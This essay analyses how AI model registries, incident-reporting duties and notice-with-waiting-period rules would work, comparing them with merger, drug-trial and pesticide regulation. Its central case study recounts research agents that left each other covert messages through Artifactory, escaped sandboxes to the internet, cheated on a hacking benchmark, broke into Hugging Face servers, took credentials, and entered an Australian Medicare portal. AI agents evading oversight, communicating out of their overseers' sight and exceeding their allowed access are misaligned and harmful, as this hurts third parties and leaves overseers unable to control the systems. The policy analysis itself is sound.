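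Information about a few systems can also show officials what to test in the rest. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades found that facial recognition systems from five companies worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred such systems and identified specific problems in each. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to run tests like these continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

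Even without a licensing law, officials can use what they learn to enforce existing law. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

The agency that receives a filing can warn others. When the invented company Ostler learned that its model's score on a virus test had risen to 62%, an agency running a registry could have told the health department. The department could then have asked companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more strictly, a safeguard that Anderljung and colleagues recommend in any case.

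Filings would also improve forecasts. Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-5's training compute from outside OpenAI. An official with the company's filings would have had the figure, and could have warned legislators sooner that compute thresholds were becoming less reliable. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research. Officials could then see whether progress was about to move faster than their schedule for reviewing standards.

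Finally, better information could lead to better rules. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act didn't address general-purpose models. Legislators had to add rules for them late in the process, after the release of ChatGPT. But secrecy can't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act.

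### What reporting would have revealed about the Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. The agents found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, and later that they could use it to reach the internet.

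In July, OpenAI gave some of these agents ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one found exposed passwords for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and took credentials and some private data.

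A model registry would almost certainly have missed this breach. OpenAI says the breach mainly involved an internal research model called IM1. Under the design by McKernon and colleagues, developers register a model before its public release, so IM1 would never have had an entry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and an entry could have recorded its hacking ability. But OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its released products have, so an entry about the released version would have understated the risk.

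With the training run reports that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, officials would have known that IM1 existed and how large it was, but probably not that it was becoming more likely to cheat and to communicate without permission as training went on. OpenAI found those trends only after the breach, when it searched its training records with better monitoring tools.

A duty to report incidents could have given officials much earlier notice. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a report within seven days of when a developer knows, or reasonably believes, that its model has tried to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access. Reports of imminent or ongoing danger would have to arrive sooner. If the bill had been law and had covered IM1, the seven-day limit would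 have worked out like this:

| When OpenAI staff learned it | What they learned | Report due | What officials could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Early June | Question OpenAI about its controls, about five weeks before the breach |
| 27 June | Agents were using the board to move through OpenAI's network | 4 July | Ask OpenAI to stop its evaluation, six days before an agent found the passwords |
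| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 27 July | Look for other victims |

The two earlier deadlines depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One team saw the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who responded to an Artifactory failure in early July didn't know about the board. The bill doesn't specify which employees must know. The clock should start when anyone responsible for training, testing or security recognises the behaviour. This rule might help the developer as much as the government, because the developer would need someone to collect these observations. Hadfield expects a similar benefit from registration, which would force companies to keep track of what they are building.

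OpenAI might have argued that the bill didn't apply, because it exempts behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to provoke it, if the model isn't in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in public use. But ExploitGym's tasks didn't include attacking Hugging Face, and the agents had first used the message board during training. Even if New York's law had been in force, its narrower definition of an incident might not have covered the agents' behaviour.

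No reporting duty could have produced a warning during the attack, because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on the 19th. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

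A registry could have helped at this point, even without an entry for IM1. An official with emergency contacts for every large developer could have phoned each one on 16 July and asked it to search its logs. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own network until the 19th, so a call might have stopped them up to three days earlier. The calls might also have led other developers to check their systems. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

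### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

A registry would not have revealed the intrusion, because an entry describes what a model can do, not which websites its agents visit. A seven-day reporting duty would have shortened the delay between August and September, but not the delay of at least a month before OpenAI found out. During that month or more, only the portal's operator had much chance of noticing the intrusion. Hadfield's proposed register of AI agents might have helped the operator trace the agent if it had shown its identifier, which an agent that breaks into a system may not do.

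The case also shows that the government receiving a report may not be the one that needs it. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department share reports with other US agencies but has no procedure for telling a foreign government. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers a similar problem for the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and argues that they should share some kinds of information with partner institutes abroad, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A warning that someone has entered the recipient country's health system should be among the information shared.

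### Whether officials could believe the filings

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach was candid in places. It disclosed that on 27 June staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board and decided to let the evaluation continue. But by the time OpenAI published the report, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and state officials were asking for documents. A developer has less reason to be candid in a routine filing that nobody can compare with another account.

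The developer may also decide what outsiders can check. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the breach, and they published a 91-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to check OpenAI's wider account, but as the company's adviser.

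Kolt and colleagues suggest penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting and using independent auditors approved by the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues would also protect employees who report safety problems. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records, summon witnesses and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. With these powers, officials would not have to accept a developer's choice of dates.

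Strict enforcement has a drawback, though. Kolt and colleagues, like Mulani and Whittlestone, share Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that regulation may discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from liability arising from their reports. Moran's bill would go much further by keeping the reports out of court and forbidding any government to use the information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger, and could sue over the same incident with evidence from other sources.

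Read literally, the ban would rule out two of the main uses of the information: enforcing existing law and writing better rules for the developers concerned. Ruling out the second seems especially unwise, because a company may reasonably object to supplying evidence against itself but has a much weaker objection to a legislature learning from the company's mistakes. A narrower clause could prevent honest reports from being used in court and still let officials draw on them when writing rules.

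### Who would read them

Mulani and Whittlestone thought a pilot scheme in Britain could start with three people: a policy manager and two technical experts. If ten developers each reported two models a year at four stages, the team would receive 80 reports a year, or about one every three working days. Three people could read that many, but they could not also repeat the tests or investigate a serious incident, given that METR and Redwood needed 91 pages to analyse one week of one incident.

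According to Kolt and colleagues, a government office can make good use of reports only if it can keep secrets, understands the technology, has the resources and legal authority to respond, and is independent enough to respond impartially. Few offices meet all these conditions. The experts may have to come from the companies that the office oversees, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise of its own is easily captured by industry. They suggest making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. That would protect independence but could make recruitment harder.

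The registry is meant to build this expertise, and it plausibly will if its staff have real work to do. Whittlestone and Clark warn of a "measurement body" that isn't connected to the parts of government that make decisions. They advise starting with small projects that answer a question some department has asked. For example, the cybersecurity agency might ask which models can find unknown flaws in common software, and the registry's staff would then know which filings to read first.

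Secrecy can also keep information from the people who need it. Kolt and colleagues would let developers send some dangerous findings only to particular agencies, such as biological results to biosecurity experts. This limits leaks, but each agency might then see only part of a problem, as teams at OpenAI did. Mulani and Whittlestone propose an agreed protocol on who may receive each piece of information. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and would require the department to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent danger. A sensible compromise would be to share the warning widely and keep the technical details with a few specialists. Hospitals, for example, need to know that a program has a dangerous flaw, but not how to exploit it.

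### False reassurance, and knowledge without power

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without visibility, a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released before officials knew it existed. It therefore calls for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. But it concedes that standard tests often miss important abilities. A low score in a filing might reflect a weak test, so an official who trusted it could be worse off than one who knew nothing and stayed cautious.

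A full register could mislead in the same way. In July 2026 it might have listed every frontier model on the market and omitted IM1. Officials could reduce this risk by stating what the register leaves out, such as internal models, and by requiring developers to disclose which dangers they have not tested for.

Governments' existing powers are often enough to investigate an incident and repair the damage, but they may not be enough to prevent one. If officials had received a report by 4 July, they could have asked OpenAI to stop its evaluation. If the company had refused, they would have had no obvious way to make it comply in the six days before an agent found the Hugging Face passwords. Computer crime law might not have helped either, because it generally punishes people who break into systems intentionally, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed".

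After the breach, the public would have asked why the government did nothing after receiving a warning, and might not have accepted that it had no power to act. Officials who expect this reaction may avoid reading filings too closely, or press developers to wait for informal approval.

ARI would solve the problem by letting the government ask a court to halt a system's development, internal use or release if its other safeguards fail. The leading developers disagree about how much power a government should have to act on what it learns. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

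A legislature that does not want to give officials the power to stop a model can still give them a duty they are able to perform. For example, it could require the office to pass any warning of an imminent attack to the likely victims and the cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. The public could then judge the office by whether it passed on the warning, instead of blaming it for failing to stop the model.

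## Notice with a waiting period in which the regulator may object

A waiting period gives officials a fixed time in which they can delay a release rather than only ask the developer to wait. American regulators already use waiting periods for company mergers and the first human trials of new drugs, and their records show how often officials object and how long companies actually wait.

### From filing to release

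The developer files a notice, and an official checks that it is complete and starts the clock. Before the time runs out, the regulator may ask for more information, extend its review or object. If it does none of these, the developer may release the model by default. Both sides can misuse every step:

| Step | How a regulator could misuse it | How a developer could misuse it | A rule that would help |
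|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Demand so much that the notice takes months to prepare | File many models at once | A fixed list of documents, and a limit on open filings per developer |
| Check for completeness | Keep sending the filing back | Leave out a bad result | One check within five working days, listing every gap |
| Start of the clock | Put off accepting the notice | File just before a holiday | Start on receipt of a complete filing, and count working days |
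| Request for more information | Ask for documents it doesn't need | Answer slowly or vaguely | One pause, for questions that could change the decision |
| Extension | Extend every review as a matter of routine | Change the model late, so that officials must repeat their tests | One extension, with written reasons |
| Objection | Object on vague grounds to gain time | Make a trivial change and file again | Listed grounds and a fast appeal |
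| Release by default | Hint that a company will regret not waiting | Advertise silence as proof of safety | A public count of models released without review |

The request for more information is the hardest step to design. If the waiting period keeps running while the developer answers, slow answers leave officials less time to review the model. Pausing it lets officials gain weeks by asking questions. Merger law pauses the waiting period, so a process with two 30-day periods can take most of a year.

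### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. According to the FTC's *FY24 HSR Annual Report for Transmittal to Congress*, the companies must usually wait 30 days from a complete filing, unless the agencies end the wait early. By agreement, only one agency investigates each deal. If that agency needs more information, it sends a "second request" for documents and data. The companies can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed. To block the merger after that, the agency must go to court.

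Companies notified the agencies of 2,006 deals in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to the DOJ (2026). The agencies issued 41 second requests. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the rate of second requests was about 2.1% and has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% since 2016. The agencies took 18 enforcement actions, equal to 0.9% of the filings. Of the DOJ's ten actions, two led to contested lawsuits, two were settlements filed with the complaints, and six ended when the companies abandoned or restructured the deal after hearing the department's concerns.

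Most companies therefore wait about a month, but the rest wait much longer. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by Akin, a law firm that advises merging companies, found that investigations with a second request that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted 9.1 months on average, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. These figures cover only investigations that became public, and they appear to include the time companies spent preparing their first filing. Of the 16 investigations Akin found in that half-year, 14 ended with the companies free to complete their deal, seven of them after a settlement.

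Some of this waiting is formally voluntary. A company can withdraw its filing and resubmit it, which gives the agency another 30 days to decide whether it needs a second request. Because they would otherwise likely face a lawsuit, companies under investigation often also sign timing agreements, promising not to close the deal for some weeks after the law would allow it.

The agencies have also made companies wait longer without changing the 30-day period. In February 2021 they stopped ending the period early for harmless deals, and they resumed only four years later, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In August 2021, during a surge of filings, the FTC began warning some companies by letter that its investigation was still open and that they would complete their mergers at their own risk. The Act lets the agencies challenge a merger even after the waiting period has expired.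 In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer filing form, which they no longer use. It delayed the start of the waiting period because companies needed more time to fill it in.

How regulators use the waiting period also depends on who is in office. The number of filings barely changed between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but second requests fell from 59 to 41. Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026), in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*, also found the agencies more willing to settle than under the previous administration. A legislature that copied these rules for AI would set the length of the waiting period, but not how readily officials used it.

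### Clinical trials

A company or university researcher must file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. The trial may begin if 30 days pass without an objection. The FDA doesn't typically send a letter of approval, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*. The agency objects by imposing a "clinical hold", which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one already under way. The agency can also hold part of a study and let the rest proceed.

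The FDA's main drug centre receives about 1,500 first applications a year. In a study of manufacturing and quality problems, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues at the FDA counted 147 commercial and 211 research applications on hold between June 2016 and June 2021, or about 72 a year. This is roughly 5% of the usual number of applications, but the true share may be higher because the researchers may not have counted holds imposed for other reasons. Even at 5%, holds seem to be more common than second requests in mergers.

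Once the FDA puts a trial on hold, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) can no longer treat the agency's silence as permission to start. Under older FDA guidance, the sponsor must wait until the agency contacts it. The FDA has 30 days to respond once the sponsor has addressed all of its concerns. If the sponsor's answer misses one, the 30 days don't begin, and under the agency's internal manual, staff have 14 days to tell the sponsor that the answer is incomplete.

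Suppose a sponsor takes 60 days to answer a hold. If the answer is complete, the sponsor should hear back by day 90. If officials find a gap after 14 days and the sponsor needs another 30 to fill it, the decision may not come until day 134. The older guidance also lets officials restart the 30 days if a sponsor adds to its answer during the review, which gives sponsors a reason to withhold a helpful late result. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), these delays are especially hard on small biotech companies.

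A sponsor may also delay a trial without being ordered to. If an official calls with a serious concern on day 28, the sponsor would be unwise to treat its first patient on day 31, because the FDA could still stop the trial after it has started.

A drug sponsor may also do much less after the waiting period than an AI developer could. If the regulator hasn't objected after 30 days, the sponsor may give the drug to the people in one monitored study, but needs a separate approval to sell it. The AI bills described below would let a developer release a model to the public as soon as the waiting period ends.

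### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to the news site MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30.

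Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government didn't finish the review in time. In that respect the bill is notice with a waiting period, and it would go well beyond the voluntary access that the administration asked for in June. But if the NSA finishes in time, the bill resembles licensing, because the developer generally has to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. A recommendation of "do not release" on day 29 would in effect be a refusal with no expiry date.

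This could encourage defensive recommendations. An official who is only halfway through a review on day 59 must choose between letting the release proceed and sending a long list of precautions to keep control of the model. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, could reduce this problem by requiring every recommendation to cite a test result and by giving developers a quick appeal.

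The regulations would also have to specify when the 30 days begin. If they began only when the NSA was satisfied that it had full access to the model, a dispute over access could last longer than the review. The merger figures show that a 60-day limit does little to restrict the total wait if it excludes the time spent collecting information.

The bill would also require a review before a developer deployed a substantially modified model. A company that made six substantial updates a year, each with a 30-day wait, would have an update waiting for almost half the year, although customers could keep using the earlier version. Delaying updates that fix security flaws could make people less safe. An exemption for urgent fixes would help, as long as developers reported each fix on the day they released it.

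The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The 2024 Act and an office that stays silent

An earlier bill had a longer review period but no clear duty to wait. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate that December, and it lapsed two weeks later. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to test its model with the office's standard evaluation, then notify the office and send it the results. The office could have reviewed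 the model and prohibited its deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

The office would have had 90 days for its review, but the text reproduced by AGORA doesn't require the developer to delay deployment during that time. It only forbids deploying a model that the office has already prohibited. A developer that had filed its notice and results could apparently have released the model the next day. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timelines and might have tried to use them to create a waiting period, but the Act did not require the Secretary to do so.

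The 90 days were also a weak limit on the office. They began with its "acceptance" of the notice, and the Act set no deadline for accepting one. The Act also didn't specify what would happen if a review ran late. The office had to announce a prohibition within five days of completing its review, so it could arguably have finished on day 200 and still banned the model. A developer could have released a model at once, but there was no date after which the office would clearly have lost its power to object.

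After a prohibition, the developer could have asked for another review within 90 days and then appealed to the Secretary, who would have had 90 more days. If either request went unanswered, the prohibition would have stood. With both steps, and five days for each announcement by the office, the process could have lasted 280 days even if everyone met every deadline. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

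The definition of a covered model caused another problem. It required the model to be "accessible to users in the United States", which an unreleased model usually isn't. A court would probably have included unreleased models anyway, since the office would otherwise have had nothing to review before deployment. Later drafters should write "intended for users" instead.

The Act would have required the office to tell Congress every year how many models it reviewed and with what results, one feature worth copying. If the office also reported how many notices it received, Congress could see how many models were released without review.

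### Nine models filed on one day

Suppose developers file nine models on the same day under the time limits in the American AI Security Act. The office can review three at a time, and each review takes 25 days. Whenever it finishes a review, it finds no reason to object and clears the model immediately.

| Day | Progress of the reviews | With release by default | If every model needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
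| 25 | Three finished; the next three begin | Three released | Three released |
| 30 | Three under way and three not started | The office extends all six reviews | No deadline |
| 50 | Six finished; the last three begin | Six released | Six released |
| 60 | The last three are 10 days into their reviews | All nine released, three without a finished review | Six released |
| 75 | All nine finished, if the office continues | No change | All nine released |

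An approval rule would delay three models by 15 days each. Without the extension, the default rule would have released six models unreviewed on day 30.

The office has enough staff for the year as a whole, since three models every 25 days is about 43 a year, but too few to review nine that arrived together. To finish all nine by day 60, it would need to review five at a time or cut each review to 20 days. Congress could pay for extra staff, but they would have little to do in quiet months. Borrowing trained reviewers from other agencies during a surge would be cheaper.

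If a model needs approval before release, a company that files five minor variants at once lengthens the queue for itself as well as its competitors. If a model can be released unless the regulator objects in time, the same five filings might take up the regulator's time until the waiting period for the company's riskiest model ends. The regulator should therefore choose the order of review itself and let related models share one filing. If it had to review filings in order of arrival, a developer could choose which of its models went unreviewed.

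### Release, internal use and later discoveries

A mistaken release is easier to undo for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, than for published weights. In June 2026, federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The withdrawal disrupted customers, but it showed that a government can get a hosted model taken down after release.

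A waiting period before release may also start too late, since a model can cause harm while it is still internal. The 2024 Act defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, and the FRONTIER Act, as printed by the U.S. House, similarly covers making a model available to third parties. Neither definition would have covered the internal model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

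Congress could make developers wait before using a model internally, as drug companies wait before the first trial, but this would slow ordinary research, including safety research on the model. A better option would be to require notice when internal use begins, without a wait, and let officials start their review then. If a company normally uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a 60-day review could take place during that time without delaying the release.

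Some dangers are discovered only after the waiting period ends. In the Ostler example, a review before release would have missed the prompting method that an outside researcher found in July, and the rule on substantial modifications would not have required another review. Regulators therefore need the power to reopen a case on new evidence, just as the FDA can suspend a clinical trial that is under way.

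The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would provide something similar. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow down or shut off a system. But the Act would cover a company offering the system to others only if the company had earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. If Congress applied this test to each new model separately, a model released in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, so the shutdown power would not cover it until at least 2028. That gap would include the months just after the model's waiting period ended, when users were most likely to discover what it could do. Counting the company's revenue from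 all its models would close the gap.

### Whether silence should mean yes

The merger figures support release by default. If every deal had needed approval, officials would have had to sign off on about 2,000 in a year to stop or change fewer than 20. Because deals could proceed by default, officials could ignore the harmless ones. Release by default also gives officials more reason to finish a review on time, since the company can go ahead if they don't, whereas under an approval rule it has to wait.

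But the regulator's silence is informative only if someone has looked at the filing. In a merger, silence usually means that an official read the papers and wasn't worried enough to ask for more. For the last three models in the queue, it means that the office ran out of time. If one filing in 50 were dangerous, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one of those three models was dangerous. Requiring approval would remove most of that risk but add 45 days of delay in total, 15 for each model. Many people would accept that delay for a model that might help someone make a virus, but it would seem excessive if the worst likely harm were a flaw the developer could fix in an afternoon.

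For hosted models, the legislature doesn't have to make this choice. The office could allow the release of the last three models on day 60, keep testing them until day 75, and have any dangerous one withdrawn. The public would then face the danger for 15 days instead of indefinitely. The law would have to let officials finish a late review and act on it, so a developer could release its model on day 60 but might later have to withdraw it.

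Open weights need a different solution because officials can't correct a mistake once the weights are public. The legislature could require express approval for these releases, which would amount to licensing them. Another bill, reported by Biometric Update, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying a model, including by publishing its weights, unless they complied with the programme. Either rule would most burden companies that compete by giving their models away, and it would achieve little if an equally capable foreign model was already free to download.

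A lighter option is to keep release by default but review open-weight models first. If three of the nine developers planned to publish their weights, the office could finish those reviews by day 25, and only hosted models would remain unreviewed on day 60. The office could review up to six open-weight models in time. With seven or more, at least one would be released before the office finished testing it, unless Congress allowed a longer wait for open weights.

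## How registration became permission in other industries, and where it did not

Registration and notice rules can change after legislators enact them. In the United States, Congress replaced lighter rules with a requirement to get permission for drugs, pesticides, radio stations and new chemicals. The European Union replaced permission with lighter rules for telecoms companies, and it abolished a general filing duty in data protection.

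| Industry | Earlier rule | Later rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | From 1938, an application took effect unless the agency objected | From 1962, no sale without approval | 24 |
| US pesticides | From 1947, officials had to register even products they disapproved of | From 1964, they could refuse; from 1972, they also had to consider the environment | 17 and 25 |
| US radio | From 1912, anyone who met the law's conditions could get a licence | From 1927, a commission could refuse | 15 |
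| US chemicals | From 1976, 90 days' notice before production | From 2016, an official finding on each new chemical first | 40 |
| EU telecoms | From 1997, a common licensing framework that allowed individual licences | From 2002, a general authorisation with at most a notification | 5 |
| EU data protection | From 1995, notice to an authority before processing personal data | From 2018, no general notice | 23 |

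### Drugs

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency refused it or extended the review, which could last up to 180 days. This was notice with a waiting period. FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* counts 13,000 applications by 1962.

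In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, doubted that the drug was safe. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day waiting period each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to thousands of babies born with severe deformities, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. The waiting period had kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because Kelsey kept sending the application back. It had not stopped the company from giving doctors more than two million tablets for loosely supervised trials, and the drug harmed some American babies too.

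Senator Estes Kefauver had held long hearings on the drug industry before the near miss with thalidomide. According to FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981), thalidomide drew public attention to legislation that was already pending. Congress passed it unanimously.

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) ended the rule that a new drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. Nobody may now sell a new drug until the agency has approved it. The agency has 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, but the Act has no clause that allows the drug to be sold if the agency misses this deadline. As under the 1938 law, the agency must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", even if they don't show that it is dangerous. The 1962 Act also required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled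 studies that the drug works.

The same Act created a register of drug factories, which still exists alongside the approval system. It also let the agency require reports of earlier tests, including animal tests, before human trials could begin. The current 30-day notice for clinical trials grew out of this provision, so Congress tightened the rules for selling a drug much more than the rules for studying one.

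Without a transitional rule, most drugs already on sale would have become illegal immediately (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). The U.S. Congress therefore treated existing applications as approved, and the FDA later reviewed whether those drugs worked. But Congress exempted from the effectiveness test older products that had been on sale, did not count as "new drugs" under the old definition, and had no application in effect.

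This last condition hurt companies that had filed. A manufacturer of drugs made from citrus extract had filed applications for seven products in the 1950s and sold two others without any. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the products with applications in effect could not use the exemption. An AI developer might reasonably worry that filing under a light regime today would expose its model to a stricter one later. Legislators could remove this worry by applying any new rule equally to all models, whether or not their developers had filed.

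### Whether approval reduced the number of new drugs

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the effects of the 1962 law. American companies introduced about 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from the earlier period to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, given the growth of the market. He concluded that the law explained essentially the whole fall, and that it did little to reduce the share of ineffective drugs, because doctors had already learned to avoid most of them.

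Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide probably made companies more careful everywhere, whatever the law required. In a simple tally, a minor variation on an existing pill also counts the same as a cure for a fatal disease.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tried to separate these explanations in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched the British one, stricter regulation roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. The comparison may understate the effect of regulation, because Britain had de facto licensing for much of the decade. After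 the country's own thalidomide disaster, its drug companies agreed that from 1964 they would not market a medicine without clearance from an expert committee.

These studies are also a limited guide to AI because Congress introduced compulsory approval and the effectiveness test in the same Act, so they can't separate the delay caused by waiting for approval from the delay caused by the expensive new trials. Requiring approval for AI models without new tests might cause much less delay, while a register could cause most of the same delay if developers had to complete years of required testing before filing.

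### Pesticides

The *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (1947) let US officials object to a pesticide but not refuse to register it. A manufacturer had to register each product with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. It submitted the label and a list of the claims it would make, and officials could ask for the formula and test results. If they thought the product broke the law, they had to explain how. But if the manufacturer insisted in writing that no correction was necessary, the Secretary of Agriculture had to register the product "under protest".

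Insisting on registration was risky because the registration came with a written warning. If a court later convicted the manufacturer of an offence described in the warning, the company faced a fine of up to $1,000 and its managers up to a year in prison. The usual maximum for a first offence was a $500 fine. The conviction also automatically ended the product's registration. But the manufacturer could keep selling the product until the government won in court.

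Shoppers could see none of this, since a label that mentioned registration counted as misbranded, presumably because buyers might have mistaken registration for approval. The rule stopped manufacturers from advertising an official endorsement, but it also meant that shoppers couldn't tell from the label whether the department had accepted a product or considered it dangerous. McKernon and colleagues would instead give registered AI developers a symbol to show the public. If their registry has to accept every complete filing, the symbol should make clear that officials have not approved the model.

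The system lasted until Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made pesticides a national issue in 1962. Until then, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, the government had regulated pesticides mainly to prevent fraud and make sure they worked. In May 1963, the President's science advisers recommended ending protest registration, and the Secretary of Agriculture agreed. The U.S. Senate's *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards* (1963) records that on the morning of Carson's testimony, Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced that the department had refused to tell reporters which products it had registered under protest. He said he would read the names on the Senate floor unless the department published a list by the end of the day.

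Ribicoff acknowledged that manufacturers rarely used the procedure, but the scandal was that officials had concluded in writing that some products were unsafe, let people buy them, and then kept the names secret. A confidential AI registry could create the same situation if an entry recorded a dangerous test result that officials had no power to act on, and even one such entry might be enough to discredit the system.

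In May 1964, the U.S. *Public Law 88-305* (1964) ended all existing protest registrations on the day it took effect. The Secretary now had to refuse to register a product if the manufacturer didn't make the corrections. He could also cancel a registration, or suspend it immediately to prevent an "imminent hazard to the public". The law let the department require a registration number on the label, although manufacturers had not been allowed to mention registration in 1947.

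Refusing a new product was much easier than removing an old one. A manufacturer could answer a cancellation notice by asking for a committee of experts chosen by the National Academy of Sciences, then object to the Secretary's decision and demand a public hearing. The deadlines allowed up to 390 days in total, not counting the hearing itself. The product could stay on sale throughout unless the Secretary suspended its registration.

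### The courts and the 1972 pesticide law

Environmental groups then used the courts to make the government apply its new powers. *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972* (Large, 1973) describes how five groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel and suspend the registrations of products containing DDT, an insecticide that builds up in animals. He issued cancellation notices for four uses but did not act on the request for suspension. He argued that only manufacturers could challenge his decisions, but in 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that the groups could sue and that an agency could not avoid review by failing to decide. In a second ruling, the court interpreted the law to mean that a substantial question about a pesticide's safety should start cancellation proceedings, in which the manufacturer had to prove the product safe.

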